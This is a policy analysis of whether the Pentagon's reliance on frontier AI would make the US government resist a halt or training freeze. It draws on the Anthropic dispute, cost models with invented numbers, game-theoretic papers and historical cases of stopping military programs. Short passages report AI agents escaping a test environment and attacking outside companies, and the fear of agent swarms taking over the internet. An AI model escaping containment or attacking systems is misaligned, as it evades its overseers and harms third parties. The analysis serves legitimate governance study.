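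Having more suppliers may even leave the Pentagon less prepared to lose all of them at once. Commanders who know they can switch models have less reason to keep people trained to work without one. Officials responded to the loss of Claude by buying more frontier AI, and there is no sign that they considered moving Maven's work back to older software or human analysts. The migration therefore shows almost nothing about how the Pentagon would cope with losing every model.

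The break is much better evidence about whether reliance protects a company. Anthropic was an American developer with one of the best models in the world, and the military had no other frontier model on its classified networks. If reliance turned suppliers into national champions, Anthropic should have been among the first to benefit. Instead, Hegseth tried to cut it off from every company that works with the military. Anthropic estimated that this would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

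Politics may explain part of this. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and his administration might have been more patient with a supplier it liked. SpaceX, for example, has proved harder to drop. But even hostile officials would have hesitated to remove a system in the middle of a war if they could not replace it, so the decision at least shows they thought they could manage without Anthropic.

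If the other developers had insisted on the same two bans, Hegseth would have had to accept the bans, do without frontier models or use the Defense Production Act. He had already threatened to use the Act against Anthropic while he still had other suppliers to turn to. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but both companies agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

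## When would military reliance make a government oppose a halt?

A government whose military relies heavily on AI has good reason to oppose a halt that would take away the models it already uses, but much less reason to oppose a freeze on training stronger models, which would leave existing ones running. Its view of a freeze depends mostly on whether its rivals would stop too. Fear of a rival can lead a government to oppose a freeze even if its military hardly uses AI.

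### Adding up the military loss

A halt can hurt a military by taking away models it uses and by stopping the better ones it would have received. If the halt also binds a rival, the military gets something back, because the rival's better models never arrive either. This gives a simple sum:

*Military loss = cost of replacing withdrawn models + value of improvements forgone − value of rivals' improvements stopped*

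The government makes its own estimates of the military loss from a halt and the danger the halt would avert. It also considers other drawbacks, such as slower economic growth and the expense of inspections. It opposes the halt if the military loss and these drawbacks together outweigh the danger.

The table works through three kinds of halt. All the numbers are inventions, and only their relative sizes matter.

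| Invented points | Remove one company | Freeze by one country | Verified freeze by both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing withdrawn models | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Improvements forgone | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Rivals' improvements stopped | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| **Military loss** | **8** | **60** | **10** |
| Other costs | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total cost** | **12** | **80** | **40** |
| Danger averted | 15 | 40 | 70 |
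| Government's response | Accepts | Opposes | Accepts |

When the government removes one company, the others keep improving their models, so the military loses little beyond the work of switching. Removing the company averts whatever danger officials fear from it. If one country freezes AI development, its military doesn't have to replace any models, but the country gives up all further progress while its rival continues. This also averts less danger than a joint freeze, since the rival may build the dangerous system instead. If both countries freeze, most of the improvements each gives up are offset by those its rival gives up.

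If the military relied twice as much on its current models, the loss from replacing any of them would double. Removing the company would then mean a loss of 18 points, and the government would oppose it. The loss from either freeze would be no larger than before.

If every model were withdrawn, the military would have no other supplier to switch to. If doing without frontier models were a loss of 50 points, adding a withdrawal to the joint freeze would raise the total loss from 40 points to 90, more than the 70 points of danger averted. The government would refuse unless the rival also gave up its models and the government valued that at 20 points or more.

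A joint freeze can even be a military gain. If the rival was catching up quickly, stopping its improvements might be worth 70 points instead of 50, which would turn the military loss into a gain of 10.

### How the sum changes over time

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that governments tend to act on a technology too late. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his reasoning that early in a technology's life "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and that by the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". In the table's terms, officials first underestimate the danger and later face too high a cost of replacement. Collingridge called a technology at that later stage entrenched. His argument fits a withdrawal of AI better than a freeze, because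 a freeze leaves in place the systems that people have organized their work around.

Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues that uncertainty makes international agreement on a new technology very hard at first, and that this obstacle shrinks as the technology matures. Lock-in, however, makes agreement harder over time.

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall treats the atomic bomb as a case of Collingridge's dilemma. In his summary of the article, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, he adds that people alive today get most of the benefits of nuclear deterrence, while other countries and future generations bear most of the expected harm. Rendall thinks the same may apply to AI. If so, a government could correctly conclude that a halt is not in its own interest, even though it would be worthwhile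 for humanity.

### Heavy use without opposition, and opposition without use

The Pentagon's position on slowing AI has changed much less than its use of AI. In May 2023, its chief information officer, John Sherman, answered "No" to a proposal for a six-month pause (Demarest, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*, 2023). No frontier model reached the Pentagon's classified networks until a year and a half later. By September 2026, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon still opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would let adversaries gain ground (Népszava, *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, 2026). Heavy use may have strengthened this opposition but can't have created it, since the Pentagon already opposed a pause in 2023.

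Congress's advisers on China also wanted to race before the military had much to lose from a halt. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Nobody could have depended on such a system, because it did not exist.

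Heavy use could still indirectly give a government more reason to oppose a freeze, because a better model is more useful to a military that can use it immediately. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two competing states, where the "winner's advantage" depends partly on how fast a lead in AI becomes a military advantage. The larger the winner's advantage, the more a state has to fear a catastrophe before it prefers to pause. Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models would, if it worked, increase the winner's advantage. On this view, the Pentagon's network approvals and trained staff matter for a freeze because they would let the military use the next model sooner, whatever it does with the current one.

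### Operational need

Commanders might oppose a halt because specific tasks would suffer without AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the war with Iran showed AI to be "at the heart of American warfighting". If they are right, suddenly withdrawing AI would meet fierce resistance.

The best test so far concerns Mythos, the Anthropic model that the National Security Agency (NSA) adopted during the Pentagon's ban on the company. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The agency, which was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks, kept its access. In mid-July, the Air Force told many large contractors to remove Anthropic's products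 from their weapons and control software by September 1, then told them within a month that they could disregard the instruction for now. The Air Force may have reversed itself for legal reasons, but the NSA's argument was plainly about what it needed for its work.

Operational need therefore got one agency an exemption from a ban the president had ordered, but it did not end the ban. The Pentagon moved most of its other classified work to new models within about six months. Officials facing a withdrawal would probably ask for exemptions first and oppose the whole policy only if they were refused.

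A military exemption would do more damage to a joint freeze, because a rival would have little reason to stop training if the American military could continue. But the NSA could keep using Mythos under a freeze without an exemption. It would lose only the successors to Mythos, and their value depends largely on whether foreign hackers are getting stronger models too.

### Rivalry

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much a country might value pausing or advancing, depending on whether its rival pauses or advances.

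| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In Gan's model, each country prefers a joint pause (2.5 points) to a race (1.0), but prefers a race to pausing alone (0.6). Gan assumes that strategic control is worth 4 points to a country and everything else about surviving is worth 1. If both countries race, they face a 40% risk of catastrophe and expect to share control equally. A country that pauses alone cuts the risk to 20% but gives up all control, so it prefers to race even though racing doubles the risk. Gan chose these values for illustration, and a government that cared less about control would pause alone.

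A country that pauses alone might also lose less than its government fears. In Gan's model, a country six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries, and it has less left to absorb as it catches up. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint pause of the same length. These figures come from a deliberately alarming scenario, and they assume that the danger ends when the first country completes the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists. Still, they suggest that the main weakness of a lone pause is that it has to be short.

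*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that competitors are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level, while a clear leader may prefer to pause even if its rival races on. The American lead is fairly small. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts it at around seven months. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated in December that China's best freely downloadable model was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

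The fear behind the rivalry may be exaggerated. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that the case for racing to superintelligence assumes the winner gains a decisive military advantage. Against a nuclear power, such an advantage would require making nuclear retaliation impossible. If AI spread gradually through the economy, as industrial technology did, other states could probably keep up militarily. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that leads are too short to be worth much, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

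These are good reasons for officials to put less value on the improvements they would give up, but they will only do so if they are willing to reconsider. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy mentions "the AI arms race" in a passage about how to design software. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that the Pentagon assumes a race without arguing that there is one. A government that starts from this assumption will find freezing AI alone unacceptable, almost regardless of how much AI its military uses.

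### Bureaucratic and contractor interests

Offices and companies can oppose a halt because it would threaten their budgets and sales. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge expected this kind of problem because he thought experts tend to be too optimistic about a technology and to serve the narrow needs of the large organizations that commission their advice. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts create similar conditions by having AI companies advise the department on its AI strategy.

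*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI companies and safety organizations of using talk of an arms race to speed up military adoption, which lowers safety standards. The companies clearly want to keep their government business. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that after AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026, the companies pitched the government ideas that would allow federal contracts to continue.

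Yet days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed their employees' request for tools to slow AI development. Defense sales are too small to determine either company's position on a freeze. A freeze could even benefit the contractors that build models into military products, since the Pentagon might spend more on adapting existing models if it could not expect better ones.

Most of the Pentagon's own offices would also have little reason to oppose a halt. A program manager whose funding depends on how many people use a tool can keep adding users during a freeze. An office created to train or plan for future models would have more reason to object. There are few public signs that the Pentagon has such offices, and its largest proposed AI purchase has no regular funding.

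### Secrecy

If the government classifies its estimates of what the military would lose in a halt, only people with security clearances can check them, and many of those people work for the agencies and contractors that use the models. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge saw secrecy rules as one obstacle to discovering bias in experts, because such rules protect key "facts" from criticism.

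This problem is worse for AI than it was for older weapons. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of them are imprecise and often wrong. Officials can sincerely disagree about how far ahead a rival is. With little outside criticism, a high estimate of the rival's progress is likely to survive, because officials usually get more blame for underestimating an enemy than for overestimating one.

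The Anthropic lawsuit shows the value of open argument. When the Pentagon had to defend in court its claim that the company might shut off Claude during an operation, it dropped the claim. In a classified debate about a halt, there might be no one able to challenge a similar claim.

Safety policy is becoming harder to track. Tucker reports that the White House worked with AI companies on secret safety measures in August 2026, while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". Such secrecy can hide evidence for a halt as well as evidence against one. If a model behaved dangerously on a classified network, the public might never know, but cleared officials would. A few alarmed officials may influence a president more than a large public campaign. Secrecy therefore makes the outcome depend heavily on a small group's views, but it does not always favor continued development.

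### Ownership of computing

A government that owns large data centers may oppose a halt to avoid wasting them. Collingridge found that projects become hard to correct when they involve long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialized infrastructure. The Pentagon's proposed $46 billion AI infrastructure fits this description. Building government facilities for AI also has support from both parties. Lawfare reports that the Biden administration had already told the Defense and Energy departments to design and build facilities for frontier AI.

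Spare capacity tends to increase demand. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "hedging circle", in which energy planners add supply in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the extra supply, and demand then grows. Military data centers could have the same effect, since the Pentagon currently lacks the computing power to give staff all the AI they want. Greater use would deepen its reliance on existing models and make withdrawing them more disruptive. A training freeze, however, would idle only the minority of machines meant for training.

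Inspection is the more serious problem, because a joint freeze requires each country to detect a secret training program in time to respond. That gets harder with every month of the freeze as the world's supply of computing grows. In Gan's example, a follower needs twelve months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the freeze, but less than six if it cheats two years later. Closer monitoring can make up for this until it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, they can sustain the agreement for almost 19 months. At twice that cost, they cannot sustain it even at the start.

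Gan's costs are illustrative and leave out the security risk of letting a rival look inside a data center. Military data centers would raise both the costs and the risk, because they would combine a lot of computing power with the strictest secrecy. The Pentagon could therefore make a joint freeze harder by owning such data centers, even if it never objected to a freeze.

Government ownership can also make it easier to stop private companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a government project could use so much computing power that nobody else would have enough to train frontier models. This would be close to a ban, and the government would not have to nationalize any company. But the government would then be the only developer, so a halt would require it to stop its own program. The Pentagon is far from this position, since companies own most of the computing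 power and Congress has not funded the new data centers.

### How military involvement could make a halt easier

A military that depends on private companies may push for more control over them. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that governments want both the expertise of companies left free to innovate and authority over what those companies do, and that these goals conflict. Fast technological change pushes governments to leave companies alone, while strong rivalry between states pushes them toward control. When both pressures are strong, Johansen and Kruck expect strict rules, oversight bodies and penalties. They find that US policy on autonomous weapons has shifted to such regulation, after earlier periods of collaboration with companies, light regulation and attempts to build the expertise inside government.

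Defense commentators are also asking for control. Dees (2026), in *A retired general's warning*, objects to fighting an AI arms race with technology that America doesn't control. *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government should be able to stop a mission-critical system, freeze an approved version, or return to an earlier one. A military with those powers would cope well with a training freeze, because it would already be used to running a fixed version without the developer's help.

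Rules and inspectors of this kind would make a halt easier to enforce without giving the government a reason to order one. The government could also use the same powers to speed up development. The demand for control helps most if something else, such as a serious accident, later persuades officials to stop.

Distrust of the models could help persuade a government to accept a halt. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes an AI agent that learned to "go right" in a game when its designers wanted it to get a coin. The two goals led to the same behavior in training, so the mistake appeared only when conditions changed. A military system might similarly learn to win battles without regard for escalation. Commanders would suffer directly from such a failure, so they have a stronger interest in reliability than most customers do.

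A freeze would give militaries time to learn what their models do badly. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites a warning that the riskiest period comes right after AI makes a new capability possible, and adds that intense competition can push states to deploy before that period ends. So far, distrust has not slowed the Pentagon. Its doubts about Claude only led it to buy other frontier models.

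The best military argument for a halt is that a joint freeze would preserve a lead. If the United States is ahead and expects China to catch up, the Pentagon gains more from stopping both countries than from continuing. China has the opposite interest. In Gan's model, the agreement lasts almost 19 months if the two countries expect equal control after a race, but less than 11 if the leader expects 55% of control, because the follower then gains less by cooperating and has more reason to cheat. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement has to serve both countries' strategic interests. That probably means offering the follower something in return, such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

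The more seriously a government takes the danger, the more inspection and lost autonomy it will accept. Finke argues that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they were convinced that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Governments that are less sure about AI may still join an agreement if they can leave it. Finke suggests a right to withdraw with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center. A signatory could then resume training before a country outside the agreement overtook it, so its generals would have one less reason to oppose joining.

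## What happened when governments tried to stop other military programs or suppliers?

The US government has stopped military programs that had powerful defenders, including a fighter jet, nuclear tests and a class of weapons. Each time, the military had an alternative, and a president was willing to overrule objections. When officials lacked a good alternative to a company, they kept it as a supplier, even when the president had threatened to punish it.

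### Lockheed: a supplier the government would not let fail

In early 1971, Lockheed Aircraft, one of the Pentagon's largest contractors, was close to bankruptcy. Losses on military contracts had weakened it, but the immediate cause was the collapse in February of Rolls-Royce, which made the engines for Lockheed's new L-1011 airliner. Lockheed's banks wanted a government guarantee before they would lend more. Nobody in the administration was trying to stop Lockheed, but officials had to decide whether to let it fail, and they chose to save it.

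Congress approved the rescue of Lockheed by margins of three votes in the House and one in the Senate. The government promised to repay up to $250 million of the company's bank loans if Lockheed could not. Opponents such as Senator William Proxmire did not want taxpayers to bear the risk of a company's mistakes. *Public Law 92-70* (1971) required audited accounts, gave a new federal board access to the company's books, and made lenders exhaust their other remedies before the government paid anything.

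Lockheed was the only company that ever applied for a guarantee under the law, according to GAO's *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*. In October 1977, Lockheed and its 24 banks replaced the guarantee with their own $100 million credit line. The government made a profit, which GAO said would go to the Treasury. Supervising the rescue was difficult, and an early GAO report describes the agency's dispute with the federal board over access to the board's records.

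*The Jetmakers*, a history of the aerospace industry, gives two reasons why the government avoids such bankruptcies. It could lose equipment that its own arsenals might not be able to make as well or as quickly, and it fears the wider economic damage. The second reason probably mattered more in Lockheed's case, since a bankruptcy court could have kept the military production lines running, and Lockheed needed the money for its airliner.

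If a frontier developer's commercial business failed, the government might give it similar help, and its military work would be one more argument for a rescue. But the Lockheed case is poor evidence about a freeze on training, because a developer could still sell its existing models during a freeze.

### SpaceX: a supplier the president threatened

In June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts after Musk criticized his tax policy. SpaceX held roughly $22 billion in government contracts, according to Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*. Breaking Defense's *Amid Trump, Musk blowup, canceling SpaceX contracts could cripple DoD launch program* (2025) reported that SpaceX was due to launch more than two dozen national security missions over the next few years, and that cancellation would probably derail the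 space operations of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

Musk in turn threatened to retire Dragon, then the only American spacecraft able to take astronauts to the International Space Station, but soon backed down (Grush and Pashankar, 2025, *Musk Walks Back Threat to Decommission Dragon Spacecraft*).

The administration then checked whether it could do without SpaceX. On June 9, an official at the General Services Administration asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for "scorecards" showing each contract's value and whether competitors were available, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). Officials concluded they could not cut most of the contracts because the Pentagon and NASA needed them, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025).

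The review is unusually direct evidence that dependence can protect a supplier, though it is not conclusive. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the quarrel was already cooling, so Trump might have kept the contracts anyway. By contrast, the Pentagon expelled Anthropic when it had two replacements lined up. Engineers can connect another company's model to existing software within months, while a rival rocket company has to build rockets and prove that they fly reliably.

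xAI, a frontier developer, is now part of SpaceX, which the government found too hard to drop. The Pentagon could still stop using xAI's Grok models and keep buying SpaceX launches. But if the government ordered xAI to stop training, SpaceX could threaten to withhold launches, which the military needs more than Grok. Musk's quick retreat over Dragon suggests that he would find such a threat hard to carry out.

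### Two aircraft with suppliers all over the country

The F-22, a stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin, had suppliers in more than 40 states, which should have made the program politically hard to end. The Obama administration nevertheless proposed in 2009 to stop at the 187 aircraft that the Air Force had already bought or ordered, and threatened to veto any bill that paid for more (Gertler 2009, *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program*).

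The Senate Armed Services Committee had added $1.75 billion for seven more F-22s. On July 21, the full Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (2009). Much of the resistance to the cut came from lawmakers worried about jobs, according to WBUR's *Senate Sides With Obama, Removes F-22 Money* (2009). In the debate, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010*, Democrat Christopher Dodd spoke against his own president. Dodd represented Connecticut, where Pratt & Whitney made the plane's engines.

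The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed more F-22s in a letter included in the Congressional Record. Vice President Joe Biden personally lobbied undecided senators, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch*. John Murtha, who controlled defense appropriations in the House and wanted more of the aircraft, said the vote had "ended the debate" and promised to move the House's F-22 money to spare parts and engines.

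When F-22 production ended, the Air Force kept the planes it had and would get the newer F-35. Lockheed Martin made the F-35 too, so the company still had other work. One version of that year's defense bill would have required the Air Force to plan how to store the F-22's special tooling, which would have made it easier to restart production.

The V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, survived a longer attempt to cancel it. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney left it out of his budget in 1989 because he thought it was too expensive for what it did. Congress restored the money year after year until the administration gave in during 1992. Members from Texas and Pennsylvania, where Bell and Boeing built the aircraft, led the opposition to canceling it. The Osprey entered service in 2007, after crashes during its development had killed 30 people.

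The F-22 and the Osprey both had suppliers across the country, so that can't explain why only the Osprey survived. A better explanation is that the Marine Corps wanted the Osprey to replace its aging helicopters, rather than the cheaper helicopters that Cheney's staff preferred. The Osprey's supporters in Congress could therefore cite military need as well as jobs. President George H. W. Bush also put much less effort into defeating the Osprey than Obama put into stopping the F-22.

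### Do factories and subcontracts decide what the military buys?

In *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* (1972), the American political scientist James Kurth offered an economic explanation for why weapons programs rarely just end, which he called the "follow-on imperative". When a production line is about to run out of work, the government gives the company a new contract, often for a similar weapon, in time to keep the line open. If this is right, the timing of contracts depends on factory schedules as well as on what enemies are doing.

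Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, pairs this with a "bail-out imperative", under which the government supports weapons producers in trouble. He compared his account with strategic, bureaucratic and democratic explanations for the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. His account fitted many of these decisions, but it did not easily fit the one to build missiles carrying several warheads for separate targets, where strategic and bureaucratic motives seemed more plausible. Kurth concluded that no single theory explains what the military buys.

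Kurth's thesis fits Lockheed well, since the company got its bailout in 1971 and its successor had the F-35 to build when F-22 production ended. It fits frontier developers poorly because they don't need a Pentagon order to keep their researchers and chips busy between models. The thesis would matter more if the government built data centers for training and then needed new projects to justify them.

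Many people also believe that contractors win votes in Congress by placing subcontracts in as many districts as possible, and politicians encourage the belief. John McCain, who led the fight against the F-22 with Carl Levin, said Congress might be the "greatest obstacle" to modernizing the military, a remark that opens Davis's *Politics and Defense Capabilities*.

Research only partly supports the belief that legislators protect military spending that benefits their local economies. In *The American Warfare State* (2014), Rebecca Thorpe reviews many case studies of legislators fighting for weapons built in their states, but notes that most statistical studies find that local economic benefits do not systematically affect members' support for military spending. Her own analysis finds a strong effect among members whose local economies rely heavily on the defense industry. A plant that dominates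 a town may therefore win much more loyalty than a small subcontract in a large city.

Few places, if any, rely on the Pentagon's AI contracts in this way, because the contracts are small. Some towns may come to rely on commercial data centers, and their representatives could then oppose a withdrawal of AI.

*The Many Lines of Defense* describes weapons buying as a shifting balance between the companies that build weapons, the services that use them and the legislators who fund them, and rejects the idea of a unified military-industrial complex. The two aircraft cases fit this description, since the services' preferences seem to have mattered more than where the suppliers were located.

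### Renouncing biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defensive measures. The military had worked on these weapons since the Second World War and had a production plant in Arkansas, but none of its operations relied on them. Disease agents act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

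The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some offensive capability, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird favored ending the program, and Nixon overruled the Chiefs. The military destroyed its stockpile within a few years. Defensive work continued at Fort Detrick, the program's research center in Maryland, and some of the laboratories there became a cancer research center.

Nixon ended the American biological weapons program without waiting for the Soviet Union to end its own. An international ban followed in 1972, but it included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing. The United States kept to its decision, although it did not learn the full scale of the deception until around 1990. Soviet cheating was less threatening because American planners had never expected to need these weapons to win a war.

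Nixon's decision to end the US biological weapons program is the clearest example of a government giving up a whole military technology without a reciprocal limit. It is also the example that fits AI least well, partly because the Pentagon has few doubts about AI's military value. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who urged Nixon's administration to end the program, argued that the United States should not pioneer biological weapons because they could give poor countries a cheap way to threaten a superpower. This argument is less persuasive for AI because frontier models are expensive and the United States leads in building them, but it becomes more persuasive if rivals can cheaply copy each advance.

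### Paying the laboratories not to test

The halt to nuclear testing is closer to a freeze on training, because it left every existing weapon in place. The United States had carried out 1,054 tests by 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Its weapons laboratories argued that American warheads had such refined designs that the military could not keep them working without tests, while cruder Russian warheads would fare better under a ban.

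*The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) gives a participant's account of how the government overcame this objection. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1985, but the Reagan administration did not respond, and pressure from the Soviet military eventually led Mikhail Gorbachev to resume. Gorbachev announced a new pause in October 1991, and his successor, Boris Yeltsin, continued it. Senator Mark Hatfield introduced a testing amendment on August 3, 1992 (Congressional Record, *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act*, 1992), and President Bush reluctantly signed the resulting law.

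The law suspended nuclear tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 for specific safety and reliability problems. It banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. In spring 1993, the laboratories' proposal reached Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, who was expected to approve all 15 tests: six for each of the two design laboratories and three for Britain. She first asked to meet with outside experts.

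Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, was one of those experts. He and Ray Kidder, a retired weapons scientist, doubted that the tests were necessary. The only new safety feature available was an explosive for submarine missile warheads that was less likely to go off in an accident, and the Navy had already rejected it. The laboratories did not appear to have specific worries about any weapon's reliability.

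Von Hippel recalls that when O'Leary seemed unconvinced, Al Narath, the director of Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, said the laboratories could "see it your way" if they got as much money for not testing as they had received for testing. Von Hippel opposed testing and was recalling a meeting from 26 years earlier, but the government did make roughly that bargain. He writes that the defense secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all opposed O'Leary, and that Clinton sided with her.

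The substitute for nuclear testing was stockpile stewardship, a program that checks warheads using computer simulations and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. According to a first-hand account published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the program's designer began by inviting a senior weapons designer and a senior scientist from each laboratory to a frank private meeting, and he found that the scientists could not resist such a hard problem. Congress established the program in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1994. When Clinton backed a complete test ban in 1995, he cited the laboratory directors' assurances, which the Department of Energy (2017) quotes.

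The laboratory directors' support for a ban was expensive. Each director named investments he considered essential to supporting it, and White House staff enforced a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the weapons program. Livermore got a $3.5 billion laser facility, which von Hippel calls a lifeline for a laboratory that some officials considered redundant. By 2019, spending on nuclear weapons work was well above Cold War levels, though the stockpile had shrunk by about 80%. Von Hippel does not attribute all of the increase to stewardship.

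The bargain did not satisfy everyone. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, 51 to 48. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary who had taken part in O'Leary's meeting, said the laboratory directors had reported a slow decline in confidence since 1992, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile*. Later evidence favors the bargain's supporters. In 2024, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons program, said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

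The United States has also kept its moratorium on nuclear testing when other countries tested. It did so while China conducted eight tests between October 1993 and July 1996. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since then, which met the condition for lifting the 1992 ban, so whether the moratorium continues now depends on each president. Trump suggested in late 2025 that he might resume testing, and the government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of an order. In September 2026, NNSA (2026) conducted an underground experiment in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, using only chemical explosives.

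Siegfried Hecker, who attended the 1993 meeting as director of Los Alamos, now defends the moratorium on military grounds. He argues that a return to testing would help Russia and China catch up, because the United States has conducted far more tests than either and has better computers. A leading AI power could make the same argument for a joint freeze. But decades of test data remained useful after testing stopped, while an AI lead of a few months would be worth much less if a rival secretly kept training.

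A similar bargain for AI might give the Pentagon the extra computing power it wants for its existing models, and pay developers to test and secure those models instead of training successors. But the same machines could make it easier to resume training. A country needs years to prepare a nuclear test, but could start a training run much sooner if it kept the chips and staff together.

### What separated the programs that stopped

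| Case | Outcome | Alternative for the military | Limit on rivals | President's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed, 1971 | Rescued | Other contractors, after a delay | None | Supported the rescue |
| SpaceX, 2025 | Kept most contracts | Few other launch companies | None | Threatened to cancel, then did not |
| V-22, 1989–92 | Survived | Helicopters the Marines did not want | None | Did little to end it |
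| F-22, 2009 | Production ended | Existing F-22s and the F-35 | None | Threatened a veto |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Renounced | Nuclear weapons | Treaty in 1972, without inspections | Ordered the halt |
| Nuclear testing, 1992 | Halted | Simulations and other experiments | Russian moratorium | Bush reluctant, Clinton committed |

All three successful attempts to stop a program had a committed president and an acceptable alternative. The alternative did not have to be ready. In 1993 the laboratories accepted money to develop one, and they kept their staff and status while developing it. Presidents may commit more readily when an alternative exists, so the two conditions are hard to separate.

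Doubts about military value helped governments stop programs, especially biological weapons. The Pentagon's leaders also doubted that they needed more F-22s, and the Navy did not want the safety change that the laboratories proposed to test. The Pentagon's leaders show no comparable doubts about frontier AI. Reciprocal limits mattered less than one would expect from the debate about AI, since only the testing moratorium began with a rival's restraint. They would probably matter more for a freeze on AI training, because officials fear foreign rivals.

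By these standards, a freeze looks fairly achievable, since the military would keep the models it already has, as it kept its F-22s and warheads. Withdrawing every model would be more like losing SpaceX as a supplier.

Six cases are too few to show how hard it is to stop a military program or supplier, especially when they are famous ones. Officials may have decided not to challenge other programs because they expected to lose, and there is little record of those decisions. Including them would make stopping look harder, while including the many small programs that end without a fight would make it look easier.

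These programs differ from AI most in who pays for them. The government could end F-22 production by no longer buying the aircraft, and nuclear tests by refusing to approve them. Frontier AI developers earn nearly all their money from civilians, so cancelling their defense contracts would not stop any training runs. A government that wanted a freeze would have to ban the work by law, and it would face opposition from investors and commercial customers, who had no stake in the weapons programs.

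## Have governments resisted limits on AI for military reasons?

Governments have mostly not resisted limits on AI for military reasons, judging by what officials have said and by the order of events. US officials who rejected calls to slow AI in 2026 talked about beating China, dismissed the danger or accused the companies of self-interest. They rarely argued that the military relied on the models. In Europe, France opposed binding rules on AI models about two years before its armed forces reached a general agreement with Mistral, the French developer it wanted to protect.

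### What the companies asked for

The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government only to support tools for slowing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive asked for an actual slowdown (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet.

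He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments help companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that the United States seek coordination with China. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so his request was much milder than a freeze, and a government that refused it would almost certainly refuse a freeze too.

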